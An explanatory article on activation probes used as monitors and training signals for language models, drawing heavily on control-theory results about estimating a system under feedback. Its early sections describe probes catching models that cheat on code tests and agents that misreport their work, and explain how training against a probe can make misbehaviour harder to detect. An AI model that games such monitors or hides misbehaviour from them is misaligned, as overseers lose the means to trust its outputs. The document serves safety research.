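# Why measuring a model's internals becomes unreliable once those measurements steer its training

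## Activation probes and the ways their scores enter training

An activation probe is a small classifier that estimates a property of a language model's behaviour, such as dishonesty or toxicity, from the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers first built probes to find out what neural networks represent. Developers now also use them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind came to use them in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

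In the last few years, several research groups have also used probe scores in training to teach models to produce responses that score low. A response can score low because the model behaved well or because the probe made a mistake, and training favours both, so a low score becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour. Control engineers have long had a theory of a closely related problem, which is how to estimate a system's properties while feedback is acting on it.

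### From activations to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for every token. These vectors are the activations. Write h for one of them. A linear probe consists of a vector of weights w, the same length as h, and a single number b. Its score is

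s = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of w and add up the products. Geometrically, w picks out one direction in the space of activations, and s measures how far h lies along it. A higher score means more of the unwanted property. Many probes also pass s through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 so that it reads as a probability.

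To fit the probe, someone collects responses, labels each one good or bad, and records the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until the bad examples score high and the good ones low. The loss is usually cross-entropy. If p is the score squeezed to between 0 and 1, a bad example adds −log p to the loss and a good one adds −log(1 − p), so confident mistakes add the most.

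In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, respond to toxic internet comments. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and fitted a toxicity probe to 500 of these averages. They tried all 34 layers and kept layer 20, where the probe did best on validation data. Their labels came from a separate text classifier. Because a probe learns to reproduce the labels it is given, it also learns the labeller's systematic errors.

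Probes need very little extra computation, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### Ranking and thresholds

The probe flags a response when the score s exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of bad responses that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good responses that it flags. Developers often choose the threshold to get a target false-positive rate. For a target of 5%, they take a set of good responses and set the threshold so that 5% of the good responses score above it.

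AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad response scores above a random good one, so 1 means every bad response scores above every good one, and 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing. Because AUROC measures only order, it can stay perfect while a threshold stops working, and a threshold can keep working while AUROC falls. In an invented example, a probe scores four good responses and four bad ones, and one of the good responses scores above the threshold of 3.5.

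| Situation | Good responses | Bad responses | AUROC | False positives at 3.5 | Recall at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When fitted | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.0 | 25% | 100% |
| Every score falls by 4 | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 0% | 25% |
| Bad responses sink among the good | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 1.5, 3.25, 4.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |

After the uniform fall, the probe still ranks every bad response above every good one but misses three of the four bad ones. Moving the threshold to −0.5 fixes this completely. When the bad responses' scores fall among those of the good ones, the false-positive rate still exactly matches the developer's target, but only 8 of the 16 good-bad pairs are in the right order, and no threshold can correct the order. Someone who looked only at recall could not tell these two failures apart.

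In practice, a probe's AUROC, false-positive rate and recall are only loosely related. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a deception probe to catch Qwen3-4B, a small open model, cheating on the tests that grade its code. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on this coding task. They used other data to set three thresholds, chosen to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On the coding task, the actual false-positive rates were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%, with recall of 13%, 51% and 88%.

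A probe with an excellent AUROC can still have poor recall at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on AI agents that misreport their own work to the user. Their probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs at a threshold meant to flag 1% of innocent turns. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

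There may be very few examples of serious misbehaviour on which to fit a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) fitted probes using between one and ten bad examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of good examples raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for their best probe designs, compared with using equal numbers of each. This is mildly encouraging, though their two tasks (spam and a standard honesty benchmark) are probably easier than detecting serious misbehaviour.

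### Fine-tuning, rollouts and the KL penalty

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data or tasks. A loss function assigns a number to the model's current behaviour, where lower is better. The gradient of the loss tells us whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples several complete responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. The update makes above-average rollouts more probable and below-average ones less probable. Wong and colleagues used GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, with 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts at every step, over 400 steps on the coding task. The reward is a number, so it can come from anything that produces one, such as a unit test, a human grader or a probe.

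Pushed hard enough, this procedure tends to find the reward function's mistakes. The standard brake is a penalty on distance from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, π the model in training, π_ref the reference model, and β the strength of the KL penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses that the model in training produces. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the reference gave it 0.1, that token adds log 5, about 1.6, to the difference for that response. Higher reward therefore comes with a penalty, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a penalty for making responses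 likely when the reference model gave them low probability.

The price applies to words. KL compares the probabilities of outputs, so a change in the activations that leaves those probabilities alone costs nothing.

### Four ways to use a score

Ordinary training scores a model's text, which can look right even when it is wrong. Honesty is the usual example. Wehner and Fritz point out that it is very hard to tell from an answer alone whether a model is being truthful, while probes have detected dishonesty with high accuracy. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) adds the concern that more capable models may satisfy an output-based objective by faking compliance, which could be harder when the objective is based on their internals.

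The other reason to use probe scores in training is their low cost. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted to teach a model to correct its own factual errors, and grading each attempt with a large model and web search cost about 90 times as much as grading it with probes. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labelling the 500 responses used to build a reward probe cost about $2.43. These methods are not routine at the largest developers. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research as a longer-term bet and expects such methods to be very awkward to fit into current frontier training systems.

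The most direct method adds the score to the loss and lets gradients flow through the probe. In one of their two set-ups, Wehner and Fritz minimise

L = L_LM + λ · p(h)

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, p(h) is the probe's toxicity probability, and λ, which they set to 1, is its weight. The probe's own weights stay fixed. Since the derivative of w·h + b with respect to h is simply w, every update carries exact information about which direction in activation space lowers the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a variant that charges max(0, 1 + s) for each token, so the pressure stops once a token scores below −1. It combines this with a KL term.

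In reinforcement learning, the probe's score can instead be part of the reward. Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's output by grades for legibility and for staying on topic. This requires the output to be calibrated, so that 0.7 means a 70% chance, and they checked this separately from AUROC. Wong and colleagues subtract a penalty, which is either proportional to the score or a fixed amount applied whenever the score crosses a threshold. No gradient passes through the probe in either case, so the model has to find lower-scoring responses by trial and error.

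The effect of a fixed penalty depends heavily on the probe's recall. In the coding task, a rollout earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag subtracted 3.0. Suppose a cheating rollout always collects both rewards. At a recall of 51%, its expected reward is 3.5 − 0.51 × 3.0, or about 2.0. An honest attempt succeeds perhaps 35% of the time (roughly the solve rate when cheating breaks out) and is falsely flagged 9.6% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.096 × 3.0, or about 1.3. Wong and colleagues do not report this comparison; it is derived from their figures. If the estimate is roughly right, cheating has the higher expected reward from the outset, before the model has learned anything about the probe.

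Trainers can also use probe scores to choose between responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. Wehner and Fritz sampled five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, then marked the one with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. These pairs depend only on the order of the scores within a prompt, so a uniform fall in every score, which ruined recall in the invented example, would leave them unchanged.

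Screening is the gentlest option because it uses the score only to discard rollouts. Wong and colleagues drop flagged rollouts from the reward comparison, so those rollouts affect training only through the KL term. Since the cheats that the probe catches are not penalized, screening gives the model much less information about the probe than a penalty does. It still selects for cheats that the probe misses, because they receive their full reward.

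When no gradient has to pass through the probe, developers can also choose which model supplies the activations. Wong and colleagues read them from the model in training, whose internal encoding of a concept may shift as it learns. Prasad and colleagues run the reward probe on a frozen (unchanged) copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, so only a change in the text can change the score.

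### Open loop, closed loop

In statistics, an estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. Its bias is the average guess minus the true value. For example, a thermometer estimates room temperature, and one that reads 2°C too high on average has a bias of 2°C.

Suppose a timer runs the boiler and this thermometer hangs on the wall. Its reading has no effect on the heating, an arrangement engineers call open loop. The thermometer shows 22°C when the room is at 20°C, and anyone with a second, accurate thermometer can find the error and subtract it.

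When a thermometer that reads 2°C too high controls a boiler through a thermostat set to 20°C, the system is a closed loop because the measurement affects the temperature being measured. The display settles at 20°C, but the room settles at 18°C. If the sensor drifts upward by another degree, the display still shows 20°C and the room cools to 17°C, so the sensor's error changes the room's temperature instead of the reading.

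*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work, describes ordinary model training as closer to open loop. Developers train a model, evaluate it afterwards, and adjust the next run. Goodfire proposes to close the loop by using measurements of the model's internals to steer it during training.

For a probe, let m be the true amount of the unwanted property in a response, on the same scale as the score, and let e = s − m be the probe error. Before training, a developer can label a sample of responses and estimate the average error, much as the second thermometer does. Between any two points in training,

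change in average s = change in average m + change in average e

If the average score falls from 0.30 to 0.10, misbehaviour may have fallen by 0.20 while the average error stayed the same, or misbehaviour may not have changed while the average error fell from 0 to −0.20. In open loop, the error may vary, but training does not push it down. In closed loop, training pushes down the sum of misbehaviour and error, and the score alone is not enough to tell which of them fell. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 warning from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Whether the score still estimates misbehaviour after training has used it depends on how the pressure divides between these two effects.

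## How feedback biases an estimate

To control a system well, engineers need to know how it responds to its input. They work this out from recorded inputs and outputs, a task called system identification. Often they have to record while a controller is running. Enqvist's lecture course at Linköping University, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, gives three reasons: the system may be unstable without its controller, a separate experiment may cost too much, or the feedback may be an inherent part of the system.

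The controller changes the input in response to the output, which contains noise, so the input comes to depend on the noise. This dependence, called input-noise correlation, can give a standard estimate of the input's effect the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Applying this result to probes requires further assumptions, because a probe estimates the amount of a property, while system identification estimates the effect of an input.

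### A thermostat that makes heating look like cooling

Let u be the power of a heater and y the temperature of the room, each measured as a difference from its usual value. Suppose that

y = b·u + e

where b is the number of degrees the room gains per unit of power, and e is everything else that moves the reading, such as the weather or noise in the sensor. A thermostat sets the power by the rule

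u = r − k·y

Here k, the feedback strength, is how much the thermostat cuts the power for each degree of excess warmth. The outside signal r covers changes in power unrelated to the temperature, such as when someone turns a dial. Each reading comes after the room and heater have settled, so both equations hold at once.

Take b = 2 and k = 1, and consider four invented days.

| Day | r | e | Power u | Temperature y |
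|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial turned up | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dial turned down | −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Cold weather | 0 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Warm weather | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

On the two days when somebody turns the dial, an extra unit of power goes with two extra degrees, which is the heater's true effect. On the cold day, the thermostat raises the power but offsets only part of the cold, so the room is one degree below normal while the heater runs one unit above normal. On the warm day, the room is one degree above normal and the heater runs one unit below. Someone with records of only the cold and warm days would conclude that the heater cools the room by one degree per unit. A straight line fitted to all four days has a slope of 0.5, a quarter of the true value.

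### What least squares converges to

Least squares fits the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the data. When both variables have an average of zero, its slope is cov(u, y)/var(u), the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. Replacing y with b·u + e gives

slope → b + cov(u, e)/var(u)

where the arrow means "converges, as the data grow, to". In open loop, the input has nothing to do with the noise, the second term is zero, and the slope converges to b. Statisticians call such an estimator consistent.

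To find the second term in closed loop, solve the two equations for u and y:

u = (r − k·e)/(1 + b·k)

y = (b·r + e)/(1 + b·k)

The noise e now appears in the input, multiplied by −k. If r and e are unrelated, then

cov(u, y) = (b·var(r) − k·var(e))/(1 + b·k)²

var(u) = (var(r) + k²·var(e))/(1 + b·k)²

and dividing one by the other gives

slope → (b·var(r) − k·var(e))/(var(r) + k²·var(e))

With b = 2, k = 1 and var(e) = 1, the limit depends on how much the outside signal varies:

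| var(r) | Share of the input's variance that comes from r | Least-squares limit (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.7 |
| 99 | 99% | 1.97 |

The formula is easier to understand as a weighted average. Let w be the share of the input's variance that comes from r, which is var(r)/(var(r) + k²·var(e)). Then the limit is w·b + (1 − w)·(−1/k), where b is the heater's true effect and −1/k depends only on the thermostat. When w is 50%, the estimate is halfway between 2 and −1. It has the wrong sign when var(r) is below 0.5, and it stays below 2 as long as any of the input comes from feedback.

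The heater is an invented example worked out in algebra, but the problem is not limited to heaters. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, treat feedback loops in engineered systems as a source of confounding, in which a hidden common cause distorts an apparent effect. They too find that a least-squares fit to data recorded under feedback can reverse the apparent direction of an effect.

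### Why more data does not help

When r never varies, the thermostat's rule reduces to u = −k·y. Every data point then lies exactly on the line y = −u/k, so the slope is −1/k regardless of the heater. Least squares has recovered the thermostat's rule solved for y, which is why the estimate is the controller's inverse with its sign changed. With k = 1, the slope would be −1 for a heater with b = 2, for one ten times as powerful, and for a broken heater with b = 0.

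The fit is also perfect. There are no residuals (differences between the data and the fitted line) to warn anyone that something is wrong.

This bias has been textbook knowledge for half a century. In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) show that in a simple loop, correlation analysis and spectral analysis, two standard techniques of the time, give the inverse of the feedback. They credit the observation to several earlier authors.

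Some variation in r makes the estimate less absurd but no more trustworthy. Suppose var(r) = 1, and the readings are independent and normally distributed. The least-squares estimate then has a standard error of about 1.5/√N, where N is the number of readings. An engineer would get roughly 0.5 ± 0.15 with 100 readings and 0.5 ± 0.015 with 10,000. The true value, 2, is far outside both ranges, and more data only narrows the error bars around the wrong number.

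*Computer Exercises in System Identification* (Automatic Control Linköping, 2023) shows the same false confidence in a more realistic system. The student exercises use 10,000 closed-loop measurements of a system whose true behaviour is known. Spectral analysis of these measurements gives an estimated response with a peak that the real system does not have, and with low uncertainty at that peak. According to the solutions, the noise and the feedback cause the peak, which could mislead anyone who did not already know the right answer.

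More data averages out random error, which is as likely to push the estimate up as down, but it doesn't remove the error from input-noise correlation, because every cold day pushes the power up and the temperature down, and every warm day does the reverse. *Estimating Closed-Loop Multiple-Input Single-Output Dynamic Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains that in closed loop, part of the disturbance is statistically predictable from the inputs, so an estimator may wrongly attribute it to the system.

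### How a delay can protect the estimate

In the settled readings, the noise and the input affect each other without any lag. Many real systems take time to respond, and this can rescue least squares. Suppose the heater's power affects the temperature one time step later:

y(t) = b·u(t−1) + v(t)

u(t) = r(t) − k·y(t)

The disturbance is now v(t), since its behaviour over time matters. The power u(t−1) depends on the disturbances up to time t−1, because the thermostat has already reacted to them, but it cannot depend on v(t), which has not happened yet. If v(t) is also white noise, meaning it is unrelated to all earlier disturbances, then u(t−1) and v(t) are unrelated, the extra term cov(u, v)/var(u) is zero, and least squares converges to b. In this simple model, it does so even when r never varies.

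Weather isn't like that, since a cold hour usually follows another cold hour. The thermostat turned up the power because of the last cold hour, and the higher power then coincides with the next one. Suppose that a fraction ρ of each disturbance carries over to the next step:

v(t) = ρ·v(t−1) + new white noise

With r fixed at zero, the temperature obeys y(t) = −b·k·y(t−1) + v(t). The correlation between one reading and the next works out at (ρ − b·k)/(1 − ρ·b·k). Because u is just −k times y, the least-squares slope is this correlation divided by −k, so

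slope → (b − ρ/k)/(1 − ρ·b·k)

In this example b is still 2, but k is lowered to 0.25, because with k = 1 each delayed correction would be twice as large as the error it was meant to fix, and the temperature would swing further and further from normal. For white noise, with ρ = 0, the formula gives the right answer of 2, but a one-step delay doesn't prevent bias when the disturbance lasts longer than the delay. At ρ = 0.5 the formula gives 0, so the heater appears to do nothing. At ρ = 0.8 it gives −2, which is the right size with the wrong sign. As ρ approaches 1, the limit approaches −1/k = −4, which is the controller's inverse, as before.

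The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the memory of the noise. The abstract of *Improved direct identification of linear systems in closed-loop operation* describes an earlier method that worked only if the system's delay was strictly greater than the order of the noise model. For the simplest kind of noise, that order is the number of steps over which a disturbance lingers. The improved method removes this condition. More general methods still usually assume some delay, though it can be in the controller instead of the system. Gustavsson and colleagues require a delay in one or the other for their main theorem.

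### The bias of the direct method

One remedy for persistent noise is to model it. Write the system as

y(t) = G₀·u(t) + H₀·e(t)

G₀ describes how present and past inputs affect the output, including any delay. H₀ is a filter that turns white noise e(t) into the actual disturbance. In the heater example with persistent weather, G₀ multiplies the input by b and delays it one step, and H₀ makes the disturbance carry over from one step to the next.

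The prediction-error method fits a model G of the system and a model H of the noise together, choosing the pair that best predicts each output from earlier data. Engineers call it a direct method when they apply it to u and y as if there were no feedback. Ordinary least squares on the delayed heater is a special case in which the engineer assumes white noise by fixing H at 1.

If H is exactly right, the method can predict the part of today's disturbance that carried over from yesterday and subtract it. Only the new white noise is left, and no earlier input can have depended on that, so the delay protects the estimate again, as it did with white noise. If H is wrong, some of the carry-over stays in the prediction errors. This carry-over is correlated with the input, so a distorted G can reduce those errors.

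Enqvist gives the size of the resulting bias at each frequency ω. Frequency matters because a model may describe slow changes well and fast ones badly. When the engineer fits G and H with separate sets of parameters, the estimate of G tends towards G₀ + B, where

|B(ω)|² = [λ₀/Φ_u(ω)] · [Φ_u^e(ω)/Φ_u(ω)] · |H₀(ω) − H(ω)|²

The terms are:

- B(ω), the bias in the estimated response at frequency ω
- λ₀, the variance of the white noise e(t)
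- Φ_u(ω), the input's spectrum, meaning how much of its variation occurs at frequency ω
- Φ_u^e(ω), the part of that spectrum that comes from noise passing through the feedback
- H₀(ω) − H(ω), the error in the noise model at that frequency.

The bias is the product of three factors, so it is small if any one of them is small. The first factor is small when the input is large compared with the noise. The second is the fraction of the input that comes from feedback, which is zero in open loop. The third is small when the noise model is accurate.

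Suppose, as an invented example, that λ₀/Φ_u is 0.25, half of the input comes from feedback, and the noise model is wrong by 0.8. Then |B|² is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.08, and the bias is about 0.28. Reducing the error in the noise model tenfold reduces the bias tenfold, to 0.028. Reducing the share of feedback tenfold, to 5%, with the total input power unchanged, reduces the bias only to about 0.09, because the bias is proportional to the square root of the share. A little outside variation therefore won't make up for a poor noise model.

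When the weather is persistent, a crude noise model is most wrong about slow variation. At ρ = 0.8, H₀ equals 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 for very slow variation and 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.56, for the fastest. An engineer who assumes white noise takes H₀ to be 1 throughout, which is off by 4 at the slow end but by only about 0.44 at the fast end.

Spectral analysis has no noise model to improve. It divides the cross-spectrum of output and input by the spectrum of the input, which amounts to doing least squares separately at each frequency. From Enqvist's closed-loop equations, its estimate converges to

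(G₀·Φ_r − F*·Φ_v)/(Φ_r + |F|²·Φ_v)

where F is the controller, F* its complex conjugate, and Φ_r and Φ_v the spectra of the outside signal and the disturbance. (Enqvist's slide has a minus sign in the denominator, but the input spectrum on an earlier slide shows that it should be a plus.) This is the static formula again, with G₀ in place of b and F in place of k.

Simulations confirm how much the direct method depends on its noise model. In *Virtual Closed Loop Identification*, Agüero, Goodwin and Van den Hof simulated a first-order system with fourth-order noise 300 times, using 10,000 data points each time, and applied the direct method with noise models of increasing order. The bias shrank as the order rose, but disappeared only at the fourth order, when the noise model could describe the noise completely. In the Linköping exercises, a model with the correct structure for the system but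 no noise model was "very different from the true system", and adding a noise model of the correct order brought it very close.

These are favourable cases, because the people running them knew the true order of the noise. Enqvist suggests fitting a model of very high order and then simplifying it, which avoids having to guess the order. This worked reasonably well in the exercises, though the high-order models were quite noisy before simplification. It is less clear what to do when the disturbance changes over time, a well-known difficulty for the direct method according to Agüero and colleagues.

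### Indirect and joint methods

Unlike the direct method, the indirect method requires knowing the controller, but it doesn't need a good noise model. The engineer measures the outside signal r and the output y, and estimates how r affects y through the whole loop. Because r is unrelated to the noise, this is an ordinary open-loop problem. The engineer then uses algebra to remove the controller's contribution.

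For the heater with settled readings, y = (b·r + e)/(1 + b·k), so regressing temperature on the dial gives a slope of

T = b/(1 + b·k) = 2/3

Solving for b gives b = T/(1 − k·T) = (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. The noise makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it in the limit.

It does require the correct value of k. If the engineer believed that k was 0.9 when it was really 1, the same T would give b = 1.67, and if she believed it was 1.1, b = 2.5. A 10% error in k therefore produces an error of 17% or 25% in b. Real controllers often depart from their specifications. Enqvist mentions saturation, when an actuator reaches its limit (a heater can't produce more than full power), as one source of such errors.

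In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off for linear systems, where direct methods are consistent if the noise model is accurate and indirect methods are consistent even if it is wrong. They chose the indirect approach for their own neural-network method for nonlinear systems because real disturbances are often too complex to model accurately. In their experiments, it outperformed direct methods when the outside signal was weak and the feedback had correlated the input with the noise. This is encouraging, but the method assumes the controller is known.

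The joint input-output method treats u and y as two outputs of one larger system, driven by r and the noise. In its simplest form, the engineer estimates how r affects u and y, then divides the effect on y by the effect on u. For the heater, a unit of r raises the power by 1/(1 + b·k) = 1/3 and the temperature by 2/3. Dividing the second by the first cancels k and gives 2. This version requires measurements of r, but not knowledge of the controller or an accurate noise model. Some joint methods don't need measurements of r either, because they model the noise that drives the loop. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, notes that the joint approach can recover the controller along with the system, but requires more computation.

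In the similar two-stage method, the engineer first uses r to predict the input u, then estimates how the output depends on that prediction. The prediction contains only the part of u that came from outside the loop, so it is unrelated to the noise.

One intermediate option is a method by Agüero and colleagues that uses an approximate controller. Its bias is small at any frequency where either the noise model or the approximate controller is accurate. In their simulations, it had little bias even with no noise model, because the approximate controller was accurate at the frequencies that mattered. For someone who knows a little about both the controller and the noise, this method seems better than relying entirely on one of them.

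If the noise model is right, the direct method is usually the best choice. Enqvist notes that it then achieves the best possible accuracy, while the indirect and joint methods typically have higher variance. The choice between the methods therefore depends mostly on which assumption an engineer is more willing to make.

### The outside signal as an instrument

The ratio in the joint method is an example of an instrumental-variable estimator. An instrument is an outside source of variation that moves the input and is unrelated to the noise. With r as the instrument, the estimate is

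cov(r, y)/cov(r, u)

Because y = b·u + e, the numerator equals b·cov(r, u) + cov(r, e). If r is unrelated to e, the last term is zero and the ratio is b. Written out for the thermostat,

cov(r, y)/cov(r, u) = [b·var(r)/(1 + b·k)] / [var(r)/(1 + b·k)] = b

This gives 2 whether var(r) is 1, 9 or 99, whereas least squares gave 0.5, 1.7 and 1.97 respectively. On the four invented days, the products of r and y add up to 12 and the products of r and u add up to 6, so the ratio is again 2. The cold and warm days add nothing to either sum because r was zero on both.

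Engineers can create an instrument by adding a signal of their own to the input. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) splits the input into an unknown feedback part and a known injected part, then uses the injected part as the instrument. Its estimator doesn't need separate measurements of what the controller is doing. The injected signal somewhat disturbs the system, which Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein (2018), in *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures*, describe as a loss of closed-loop performance.

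The instrument must be unrelated to the noise. Suppose people tend to turn up the dial when it is cold outside, so that cov(r, e) is −0.2 when r and e each have a variance of 1. The estimate then converges to (2 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2) = 1.5. This small correlation removes a quarter of the heater's apparent effect, and more data will not correct the error. The dial is now part of a second feedback loop, which runs through the people in the room. A randomly generated signal avoids this problem because the weather cannot influence it.

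The instrument must also move the input enough to measure. For the thermostat with independent readings, the standard error of the instrumental estimate is approximately

(1 + b·k)·sd(e)/(sd(r)·√N)

where sd means standard deviation. With b = 2, k = 1, equal variances and 100 readings, this comes to 0.3. That is twice the standard error of least squares, but it surrounds the right value. If k rises to 9, the standard error rises to 1.9, about as large as the effect itself. A strong thermostat counteracts the dial almost as effectively as it counteracts the weather, so very little of the outside variation remains in the data.

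*Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) finds the same pattern for direct, indirect and joint estimates that take a ratio at each frequency, which are inaccurate where control is good. It also points out that such ratios can have infinite variance in a finite sample, because noise occasionally brings the denominator close to zero. An estimator that uses a weak instrument can therefore occasionally be very wrong, even though it is consistent. If r never varies, both covariances are zero and the estimator is undefined.

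## When a system under feedback can be identified

An unknown quantity is identifiable if only one value of it would fit an unlimited amount of data. When someone moves the thermostat's dial, the records contain enough information to determine the heater's true effect, and a better method can remove the bias of least squares. When nobody moves it, several systems may fit the records equally well, in which case no method can determine which is right. Identifiability depends on what happened during the experiment and what the engineer already knows, whereas bias depends on how the engineer analyses the data.

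A probe's average score is the simplest case of the same problem, because many combinations of misbehaviour and probe error add up to the same score.

### Two rooms with identical records

Suppose the room now retains some of its warmth from one time step to the next:

y(t) = −a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t)

Here e is white noise, while y, u and b mean the same as before. The number −a is the share of any excess warmth that remains one step later, so a is negative. The thermostat follows the rule u(t) = −f·y(t), and nobody touches the dial. Substituting this rule gives

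y(t) = −(a + b·f)·y(t−1) + e(t)

so the temperatures depend on a and b only through the sum a + b·f.

When f is 0.4, a draughty room with a = −0.8 and b = 0.5 has the same value of a + b·f, −0.6, as a sealed room with a = −1.0 and b = 1.0. If a gust of warm air heats each room by one degree, the thermostat cuts the power by 0.4 units. The draughty room keeps 0.8 of the degree and loses another 0.2 because of the lower power. The sealed room would keep the whole degree, but the lower power reduces it by 0.4. Both are then 0.6 degrees above normal, and their temperatures remain equal as long as the same disturbances reach them.

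The difference appears when someone switches the thermostat off. The draughty room loses a fifth of its excess warmth at every step and soon returns to normal. The sealed room loses none, so disturbances accumulate and its temperature drifts without limit. An engineer with years of records from the working thermostat could not predict which of these would happen.

Many other rooms fit too. Pelckmans gives the full set of solutions for this model as a + f·γ and b − γ, for any number γ. Starting from the draughty room, γ = 0.5 gives a = −0.6 and b = 0, which describes an even draughtier room with a broken heater. With γ = 1.5, b is −1.0, so the heater cools the room.

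The heater acts with a delay, the noise is white, and the model describes both correctly, so none of the causes of bias from the previous section applies here. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing the thermostat's gain doesn't help either, although the indirect method relies on that knowledge. They add that if maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, cannot identify the system, no other method based on u and y will. In this example, any given set of records is equally probable under every pair on the line.

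Information from outside the data can make the parameters identifiable. If the engineer knows from the building's plans that a is −0.8, then b must be (−0.6 + 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5. Similarly, least squares could find b for the delayed heater with white noise, even with the dial fixed, because that model had no a to estimate.

### Changing the controller

The engineer can also change the thermostat's gain and see what happens.

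| Gain f | a + b·f, draughty room | a + b·f, sealed room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (thermostat off) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

If the records give −0.6 at a gain of 0.4 and −0.4 at a gain of 0.8, then a + 0.4b = −0.6 and a + 0.8b = −0.4. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.4b = 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = −0.8. Pelckmans shows that the solution is unique if and only if the two gains differ.

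Any difference between the two gains is enough in theory, but a small difference makes the estimate of b more sensitive to measurement error. The estimate is the change in a + b·f divided by the change in f. If the engineer misjudges the change in a + b·f by 0.02, the error in b is 0.05 with gains of 0.4 and 0.8, but 0.2 with gains of 0.4 and 0.5. The calculation also assumes that a and b stay the same when the gain changes. If someone opens a window at the moment of the switch, the two equations no longer share the same a and b.

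For systems with several inputs and outputs, Gustavsson and colleagues show that switching between controllers can work only with at least 1 + n_u/n_y controllers, where n_u is the number of inputs and n_y the number of outputs. A system with one input and one output needs at least two controllers, and one with three inputs and one output needs at least four. The controllers must also differ suitably, which is a mild condition when the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal. Switching suits processes that need tight control. Keeping the output of such a process steady while adding an outside signal might require a nearly optimal controller, and it may be easier to find several that are good enough.

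### Persistent excitation

An outside signal can identify the room without any change of gain. If the thermostat's rule is u(t) = r(t) − f·y(t), then

y(t) = −(a + b·f)·y(t−1) + b·r(t−1) + e(t)

and the effect of r on the next temperature is b, whatever the feedback does. This variation from outside the feedback is called excitation.

Without jitter in r, more data never helps to identify b. Even a slight jitter makes b identifiable, though the estimate may be too imprecise to be useful. If r is white noise, the standard error of b is about sd(e)/(sd(r)·√N) for N readings. When the jitter is a hundredth of the size of the disturbances, 10,000 readings give a standard error of 1, which is twice the true b of the draughty room. A million readings, a hundred times as many, reduce it only to 0.1.

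Identification doesn't require a record of the outside signal r, as long as the records of u and y are accurate. In the main theorem of Gustavsson and colleagues, this signal can be noise inside the controller or changes in its set point. *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback* (Anderson and Gevers, 1982) studies cases where the feedback is unknown, such as a person working the controls by hand, and the engineer cannot inject a test signal. Irregularities in the operator's actions can then supply the excitation. They may depend partly on the disturbance, but they must not simply be reactions to it.

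How varied the outside signal has to be depends on how many unknowns the experiment must determine. To measure this, take m consecutive values of r and stack them in a vector:

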